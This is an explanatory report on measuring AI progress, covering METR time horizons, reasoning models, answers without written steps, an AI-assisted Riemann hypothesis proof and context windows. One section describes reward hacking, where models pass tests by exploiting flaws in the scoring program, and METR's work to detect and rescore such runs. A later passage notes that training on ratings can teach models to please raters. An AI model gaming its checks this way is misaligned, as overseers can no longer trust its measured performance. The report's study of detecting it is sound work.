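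The Epoch index shows a similar pause in the year after GPT-4, which makes the pause less likely to be a quirk of METR's tasks. But a forecaster who starts a trend line just after a pause may mistake temporary catch-up for a permanent pace. The original paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but its researchers had little confidence in that shorter trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

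Changing the tasks can alter the doubling time even when the models stay the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others for its January revision. GPT-4's estimated task length fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Because the earlier models' estimates fell and the later models' rose, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

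METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. It also moved its tests to different software, but the move explains only a small part of the change. When METR ran three models on the new tasks using both the old and new software, each model's horizon was almost the same on both.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of the 228 tasks, found that the logarithm of human time predicts difficulty for models well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The record time horizon passed through that range between GPT-4 and o1, when the pace of growth seemed to change. A kink there could make the horizon stall or jump even if the models' ability rose steadily, so some of the apparent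 acceleration in 2024 may be due to the tasks rather than faster improvement in the models.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect the difference comes from the benchmark's estimates of how long each problem takes a human. Annotators guessed these times, and they underestimated how long the easiest problems take METR's contractors. This makes weak models' horizons too short, so later growth looks too fast.

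*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons on the WeirdML benchmark and finds that they double every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Its horizons are much longer than METR's, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas as different as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found exponential trends there too, though the horizons again differed widely. A doubling time of several months therefore seems fairly robust, but a figure such as "a 12-hour horizon" means little unless the kind of task is specified.

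METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse than on coding. Faisal, again citing The Information, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

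The doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the earlier estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It shows that growth remained fast, but it isn't evidence of further acceleration because both the tasks and the models have changed. After the January revision, *METR Time Horizons* had put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so no slowdown is visible yet.

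### Testing the forecasts on Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 had a record horizon of an estimated 720 minutes, but extrapolating linearly in minutes from GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier would have predicted 87. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 713 days later, in February 2025. At that rate, it would have risen by another 27 minutes in the 346 days before Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

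| Method, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast for February 2026 | Estimate divided by forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line in minutes through GPT-4 | 87 minutes | 8.2 |
| Doubling every 207 days (trend since 2019) | 191 minutes | 3.8 |
| Exponential through GPT-4 (doubling every 174 days) | 238 minutes | 3.0 |
| Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 374 minutes | 1.9 |
| Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | 888 minutes | 0.8 |

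Extrapolating exponentially instead of linearly removes much of the error, but an exponential at the old pace is still too low by a factor of three or four. The first three forecasts fall below the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours (318 minutes). The last two are closer partly because METR calculated their doubling times in January 2026, using models released after the date of the hypothetical forecast.

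The test uses values from before the March 2026 correction for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the corrected value for Claude Opus 4.6. The correction mostly lowered the horizons of recent models, so without it the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 might have been as high as 15 hours. If mixing the values has any effect, it makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Forecasting over a shorter period is much easier. A straight line in minutes through o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives 385 minutes for February 2026, only ten weeks after Opus 4.5's release. An exponential through the same points gives 441 minutes. Both forecasts are too low, but they are close to each other and within METR's wide interval.

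For September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the straight line from GPT-4 through Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts a task length of 104 minutes. The doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days predict 6, 19 and 76 hours. The actual figure was a working week, which at 40 hours falls between the last two predictions. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but no plausible difference between task suites would explain why the linear forecast was 23 times too low.

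### How far to trust the longest horizons

METR has few tasks at the lengths that matter most. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons fell for much of 2025. It adds that the topics of those tasks are public, so a company could raise its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training its models on similar work. The January revision increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the others.

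METR also needs tasks that a model usually fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its interval extends so high, from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has insisted that the noise in these figures is extreme. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) shows that the revised suite was already nearly saturated.

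*You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's intervals can't even separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was plainly better. That criticism is fair if readers compare only the two points on the chart. But both models did the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks moves both estimates in the same direction. Their intervals can therefore overlap even when there is strong evidence that one model is better. A proper comparison would use the difference between the models' results on each task.

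Some researchers exclude the longest time horizons because those estimates are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule and fits its trends only to models with horizons of up to 16 hours. But dropping models because they scored too high tends to flatten the trend line, so the resulting forecast may be slightly too cautious.

The human times are open to question too. METR's contractors started each task without knowing its background, as a new employee would. METR found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to fix the same problems, so a horizon of 12 hours may correspond to an hour or two for someone who knows the code well. Almost half of the human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and METR doesn't count those attempts when it estimates a task's length. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small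 and biased sample of people.

These objections weaken claims about the level of the horizon more than claims about its growth. If every human time were ten times too long, correcting them would shrink all horizons tenfold but leave the doubling time the same. Models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, which is almost two years at the 7-month pace and one year at the 3.6-month pace. The growth rate changes only if the error depends on task length. It could well do so here, because METR timed people on most of the short tasks but estimated the length of most of the long ones. If its estimates for long tasks were twice the true length, only the newest models' horizons would be inflated, and the measured growth would include one doubling too many.

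Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work. In the original study, the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, a smaller gap than the original study measured.

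The 80% and 50% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days respectively. An 80% horizon that is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon is therefore about 2.3 doublings behind it. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could easily distort the result.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a lead author of the original study, says many people overstate how precise the measurements are, though he still believes the core results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on real research work inside AI companies are far shorter and grow more slowly.

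### What counts as success when a model cheats

A model can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review these runs and decide whether to change the scores. In the January revision, METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on.

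Counting cheating runs differently can change a model's time horizon a great deal. Suppose a model completes half of a set of 8-hour tasks without cheating and passes another 10% by cheating. If the cheating runs count as failures, its 50% horizon is 8 hours. If they count as successes, its success rate is 60% and its odds of success are 1.5 times as high. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the horizon becomes 8 × 1.5^(1/0.81), or about 13 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gives about 10.5 hours.

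At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap between 8 and 13 hours equals two and a half months of progress. Scoring cheating the same way for every model would preserve the trend if all models cheated equally often. If newer models cheat more, counting their cheating as success makes growth look faster than it is, while counting it as failure may exclude tasks that the models could have solved honestly.

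## What did reasoning models change?

The first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, started about 5 points above the trend for other models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reasoning models have since improved more than twice as fast as that trend, and by June 2026 the faster pace accounted for about three-quarters of their lead over it. Their most striking results are in subjects where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026, one helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

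### How reasoning training works

A language model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If a problem needs more computation than that, the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it might write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two to get 4,042. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

Long chains of reasoning easily go wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 50-step chain without error only about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 60%. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore let a model solve a whole class of problems that it usually failed before.

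Reinforcement learning improves the chains by rewarding those that end in the right answer. The model attempts the same problem many times, and a program gives each attempt i a reward r_i, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version, training then changes the model's parameters θ according to

Δθ ∝ Σ (r_i − r̄) × ∇ log p(chain i),

where r̄ is the average reward and p(chain i) is the probability that the model writes that chain. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chain more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, r̄ is 0.25, so the right chains get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result, become more common even though nobody has shown the model how to reason. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing,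 so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1, reported that the model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose smoothly with the computation spent on this training and on each answer. Both charts showed computation on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each equal gain requires multiplying computation by the same factor. If ten times as much computation adds 15 percentage points, adding another 15 takes a hundred times the original amount.

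DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, and the R1 paper showed that even a simple version of the training works. The table compares R1 and other early reasoning models with similar models from the same companies, using Epoch AI's index scores from September 2026. As far as is known, the models in each pair are closely related, so the difference in their scores gives a rough idea of what reasoning added.

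| Without reasoning | Score | With reasoning | Score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |

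Three of the four differences are around 6 points. The Gemini pair is the exception, but the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash is unusually uncertain, with a 90% interval from 124 to 137.

The early gains were also uneven across subjects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* contrasted o1's impressive performance in mathematics and programming competitions with its modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

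### One jump or a faster pace?

If reasoning training gave models a single boost, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models allow a check. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 points and the other at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

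By 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the reasoning line had reached 162.0. The older line, extended to the same date, gives 143.7. Only 4.7 of the 18 points between them come from the initial jump, and the rest from the steeper slope. Adding only the jump to the old trend would have given a forecast of 148.4, which is 14 points below Claude Fable 5's actual score.

GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of GPT-5.5 for fast replies, gives some indication of what might have happened without reasoning. It scored 143.6 in May 2026, almost exactly what extending the older trend line would predict (143.1) and 15 points below GPT-5.5. The comparison may exaggerate the value of reasoning, since the Instant version could also be a smaller model.

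The speed-up in METR's time horizons, like the one on the Epoch index, may have begun too early for reasoning to explain it. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on LessWrong, dates it to February or March 2024, several months before o1-preview, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. It also rules out reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of answers, because OpenAI had used that method since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead dates the METR speed-up to October 2024, just after o1-preview. Because these estimates differ by seven or eight months, the timing of the speed-up is weak evidence about its cause.

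Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the faster pace may be temporary because AI companies are expanding expensive new training methods from a very low starting point. At first, a company can multiply its spending on such a method many times without greatly increasing its total costs, but it can't do so indefinitely. He also doubts that AI help with programming caused the speed-up, because he estimates that the speed-up came at least 18 months before that help made much difference to researchers. The index had not slowed by June 2026, nearly two years after o1-preview.

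### Are the gains bought with more computation per answer?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reasoning models' gains depend on rapidly rising inference costs. OpenAI's charts for o1 give this view some support, because they show that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. When a company raises scores by spending more on each answer from the same model, every further gain is more expensive to use. But it can also raise scores by training a model that gives better answers for the same spending.

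OpenAI's Pro models use more computation per answer than the standard versions released on the same day, so comparing the two shows how much extra computation raises scores at a given time. On Epoch AI's index, the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points higher than the standard ones. The largest of these differences equals less than three months of progress at the frontier. OpenAI's standard models improved by 11 points in the eleven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

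Smaller models, which are normally cheaper to run, have also caught up quickly. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 149.3 in March 2026, less than a point below GPT-5's score seven months earlier. This suggests that high scores don't depend only on heavy spending per answer.

None of this refutes Ord's argument, because the index doesn't record what each answer cost. The standard models may have written longer chains of thought with every release. If so, part of their 11-point gain also came from higher spending per answer. A stricter test is to prevent the models from writing any intermediate steps and see whether they still improve from one release to the next.

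### What can models do without written steps?

*Think Fast* measured how long a task models can handle when they have to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). Using data from 2019 to April 2026, it made a median forecast that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it projected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably passed 7 minutes in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, puts the model's 50% horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems.

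The team used 37 benchmarks, 31 of which require a single-token answer. They instructed Astra to answer at once, without planning or checking, and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning. Like METR, they compared success rates with the time each task takes people. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a horizon of 3 minutes on the earlier test. Going from 3 minutes to about 20 in under five months would mean nearly three doublings, but the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so the growth rate is very uncertain.

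The estimate for Astra also depends on the assumption that it would fail ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks, leaving too few difficult tasks to show where it starts to fail.

| Short-answer benchmarks included | Astra's estimated 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| All 31 real benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
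| The same, plus 10 imaginary ones that Astra fails | 19 minutes |
| Real benchmarks that still show varied results | 9 minutes |

When one reader asked what evidence justified the imaginary failures, the reply was that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would almost certainly fail much longer ones. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't determine how many benchmarks of imaginary failures to add, and different choices gave median horizons between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. Removing the benchmarks that Astra has nearly solved probably makes the estimate too low, because those are the ones it did best on.

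Comparing raw scores doesn't require those assumptions. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the first ARC-AGI puzzles. N-hop lookup requires a series of lookups, each using the result of the previous one.

| Benchmark, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
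| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Longer answers can't easily explain these gains, since neither model could write out its reasoning. The gains suggest that the underlying model also improved, which counts against the strongest version of the cost argument. Astra had a different system prompt from GPT-5.5 and one attempt per question instead of eight, but the researchers don't think this meaningfully affected the results.

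Reasoning training may also account for part of the improvement in immediate answers. Training a model on long chains of reasoning that lead to right answers changes the same parameters it uses to answer immediately, so it may learn to do some of the steps without writing them out. A larger model might also improve for other reasons, and the test doesn't separate these explanations.

In another experiment, the researchers added a meaningless list of numbers, counting up from 1, to the end of each question. With 500 numbers, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 points, although it still wrote no reasoning. The extra tokens seem to have allowed it to do more computation, so part of the value of a written chain of reasoning may come from its length rather than its content. The numbers made little difference on several other tests, and a short list lowered the score on one of them.

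### Research mathematics in autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether an AI proof was still several years away. At that point, AI had proved only that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line where the hypothesis places them.

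Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The main risk is that such a proof may establish something slightly different from the intended theorem. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file, using a definition that experts had already examined. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs written in different languages accepted the proof.

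Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

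Claude's contribution is harder to verify than the proof because the checks don't show who had which idea. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes six weeks of work in which he chose promising directions and Claude proposed and developed arguments. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, also thought that Alpöge was central to choosing the ideas. Anthropic had a financial interest in the story because it was about to go public.

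A human mathematician may also have been close to a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used a different approach and no AI. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, considers it credible and without major gaps. But Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Masullo still has substantive gaps to fill. If his proof holds up, people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, though Claude and Alpöge took much less time than his twelve years.

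Mathematicians may need a long time to understand what Claude and Alpöge did. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of it, and his attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines within days. A few leading mathematicians have begun to follow the argument.

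The evidence for other results from the same autumn is weaker. In October, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical papers by one of its models. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372. McBurnett downloaded the formal proofs and found them internally consistent, but he says he did not understand them. His check shows that the proofs follow Lean's rules, but not that each one proves what the accompanying paper claims. The volunteers carefully examined that question for the Riemann hypothesis.

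According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, OpenAI also says it has found the exact limit on how efficiently computers can multiply matrices, a question researchers had worked on for almost sixty years. OpenAI and Anthropic have separately presented proofs about VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems whose relationship resembles that of the better-known P and NP. It is somewhat reassuring that two companies worked on the same problem, but that isn't independent verification. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

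These results show that models' mathematical ability has moved far past school competitions, where the best models already score close to the maximum. They don't provide a growth rate, because there is no common scale for comparing theorems.

### Why gains are greatest where answers can be checked

During training, a reliable check can identify which chains of reasoning to reinforce, without a person having to read them. After training, it can pick out a successful attempt from a large number of failures. For example, if a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker will recognise it without anyone having to read all 500.

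There is no equivalent for a novel or a business strategy. People can rate such work, but they are slow and often disagree, and training on their ratings can teach a model to write what raters like instead of what is good. In the same issue that celebrated the Riemann proof, thezvi called AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one person's judgement, but it fits the pattern. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that models could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

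However, tasks that are easy to check can still be hard. A program can verify a sudoku solution instantly, but Astra solved only 31% of the puzzles without written steps, probably because sudoku usually requires trying possibilities and going back when they fail.

In physics, a model can check its algebra, but only an experiment can show whether a theory describes the world, and experiments take time and money. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Reinforcement learning depends on a very large number of attempts with quick feedback, so the speed at which laboratories can test ideas may limit progress in experimental subjects.

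## How far have context windows grown, and how much of them can models use?

A context window holds everything a model works with at once, including the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own chain of thought. GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens in March 2023, or 32,768 in a larger version, and most leading models of late 2026 have about a million. The longest window reached a million tokens within a year of GPT-4's release. The main companies have hardly gone beyond that since, but their models have become much better at using long contexts.

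### What fits in a window

According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Epoch AI's rules of thumb are 4 tokens for every 3 words, 250 to 500 words per page and 10 tokens per line of code. By these rules, a million tokens are about 750,000 words (1,500 to 3,000 pages) or 100,000 lines of code.

| Model | Date | Window in tokens | Pages of 500 words | Lines of code |
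| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 | 12 | 800 |
| GPT-4, larger version | March 2023 | 32,768 | 49 | 3,300 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 100,000 | 150 | 10,000 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 | 300 | 20,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, early testing | February 2024 | 1 million | 1,500 | 100,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 2 million | 3,000 | 200,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 15,000 | 1 million |
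| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million | 1,500 | 100,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.05 million | 1,600 | 105,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 1.05 million | 1,600 | 105,000 |
| SubQ Savant | December 2026 | 4 million | 6,000 | 400,000 |

Input and output share the window. OpenAI's documentation lists limits of 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output for GPT-6 Astra. Users may also get a much smaller window than the model supports. AI Toolbox lists 32,000 tokens for people who use the Gemini app without a paid plan, and a million only for those on the two most expensive plans.

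### Why long inputs are expensive

Language models use attention to relate the words of a text to each other. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average those tokens' values.

Attention makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, so its work grows roughly with the square of the length. A window of 1,048,576 tokens is 128 times as long as GPT-4's first window and needs about 16,000 times as many comparisons. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to n, so attention's share of the total rises from a small part in a short text to most of it in a very long one.

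The model also keeps the keys and values in memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. This cache takes up

memory = 2 × L × H × d × b × n bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value pairs that each layer stores per token, d the length of each list and b the number of bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values both need space. With 80 layers, 8 pairs, lists of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes. The cache is 2.7 GB for 8,192 tokens and 344 GB for 1,048,576. The longer one would fill more than four of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 data-centre chips, before counting the model itself, and is far beyond any home graphics card.

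Long prompts are slower and more expensive to process. A model can take more than two minutes to read a full-length input before it writes anything, according to aicentral's *The million token models*. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the rate for the whole request if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one of 900,000 costs $18. An agent that takes 100 steps with 500,000 tokens in its window is billed for those tokens 100 times, or about $100 even at the discounted rate for text the model has already processed. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its surcharge for long prompts in March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

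### A few jumps, then a plateau

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, with a 90% interval from 10 to 50. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length, using models whose windows were among the ten longest when they came out. The first ten models in the data qualify automatically, and the short windows among them, such as Llama 2's 4,000 tokens, make the line steeper. The longest window available grew about 16-fold a year from the longer-window version of GPT-4 to Llama 4 Scout, which is within Epoch's interval but well below 30.

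Much of the growth came in a single release, when Gemini went from 32,000 tokens to a million, as Google's *What is a long context window?* describes. Other companies caught up over the next two years. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 4 later that year. No trend line fits this pattern well, and forecasts for November 2026 vary enormously with the method.

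| Method | Forecast for November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Doubling every two years from 128,000 tokens in late 2023 | 0.36 million |
| Straight line through GPT-4 (32,768) and Claude 2.1 | 0.93 million |
| Straight line through GPT-4 (32,768) and Gemini 1.5 Pro in early testing | 3.9 million |
| Tenfold a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1 million in June 2025 | 28 million |
| 30-fold a year from the same starting point | 140 million |

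Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* forecasts a doubling every two years, based on OpenAI's models since 2018. That rate gives a window about a third as long as Gemini 4 Neon's 1.05 million tokens, while Epoch's central growth rate gives one more than 100 times too long. Linear extrapolation in tokens is more accurate than either exponential at Epoch's rates. One of the two straight lines is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the actual record looked nothing like that line. For this measure, a straight line was not systematically too low, and moving its end point by three months changed the forecast fourfold.

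AINews' *Context Drought* attributes the plateau to a worldwide shortage of memory chips. This is plausible because, by the cache formula, doubling the window doubles the memory each full-length conversation needs. But companies also decide how much of a model's capacity to sell. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it initially offered 200,000. Longer windows are also less attractive if models use them badly or if cheaper workarounds exist.

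The main exception comes from Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami. In May 2026 it advertised a window of 12 million tokens and plans for 50 million, according to SoylentNews. Its reasoning model, SubQ Savant, came out in December with a window of 4 million tokens.

### How developers made windows longer

Attention by itself ignores word order, so developers have to encode each token's position. A common method rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle mθ, where m is the token's position. The comparison between tokens at positions m and k then depends on (m − k)θ, which reflects only the distance between them. Training on texts of 8,000 tokens doesn't cover the angles that greater distances produce, and the model usually fails on longer texts. Dividing θ by four fits 32,000 positions into the range of angles used in training. This makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart,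 so developers then train the model further on long documents.

Another advance, FlashAttention, handles the comparisons in small blocks and never stores the full table of results. This avoids the quadratic growth in memory for the table, but the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length. Rickard credits FlashAttention with ending the quadratic growth of attention, which is true only of that memory.

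Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. Google's open-weight model *Gemma 4 31B* alternates between layers that look back only a short distance and layers that cover the whole text. If five out of six layers in the earlier example looked back only 1,024 tokens, those layers would make about a five-hundredth as many comparisons as they would if they covered the whole text. The total cache would shrink from 344 GB to a little under 60 GB.

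DeepSeek's version instead selects a small subset of earlier tokens for each new one. SoylentNews points out that the selector still scores every earlier token, so that step remains quadratic, though each score takes less work. Subquadratic claims that its selection method avoids this and that total work grows in proportion to length. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a 23-fold saving per attention layer at 128,000 tokens and a 575-fold saving at 4 million. The saving grows almost in proportion to length, as it would if total work were linear, but these are the company's own figures.

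Skipping comparisons is safe only if the skipped tokens don't matter. A model can't always predict which tokens will matter, because a detail on page 3 may become important only on page 900.

### Finding a passage and using it

In the simplest test of a long window, called "needle in a haystack", the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model for it. Google Cloud's *Long context* claims retrieval above 99% for Gemini's million-token window. But an ordinary search function could pass many such tests, because the hidden sentence often shares words with the question and looks out of place.

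Researchers therefore made harder tests. NoLiMa removes the words that the question shares with the relevant text, so a model has to connect, say, a question about a city with a sentence about someone who lives beside its opera house. In the original 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's score fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens. RULER has 13 artificial tasks, some of which require following a chain of references or finding the most frequent words. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) examined how performance changes as the input gets longer, and its title has become a common name for the decline.

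Part of the difficulty comes from the attention weights, which have to add up to 1. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model*, explains that more attention to one token means less for the others. The weight on a token whose comparison score is s points above that of n equally irrelevant tokens is

weight = e^s / (e^s + n).

With s = 10, the important token gets 73% of the weight among 8,192 others but only 2% among a million. This is a simplification, because real models have many attention mechanisms working in parallel and can learn to make s larger. But it shows why irrelevant text can do harm, and Savinov advises leaving it out.

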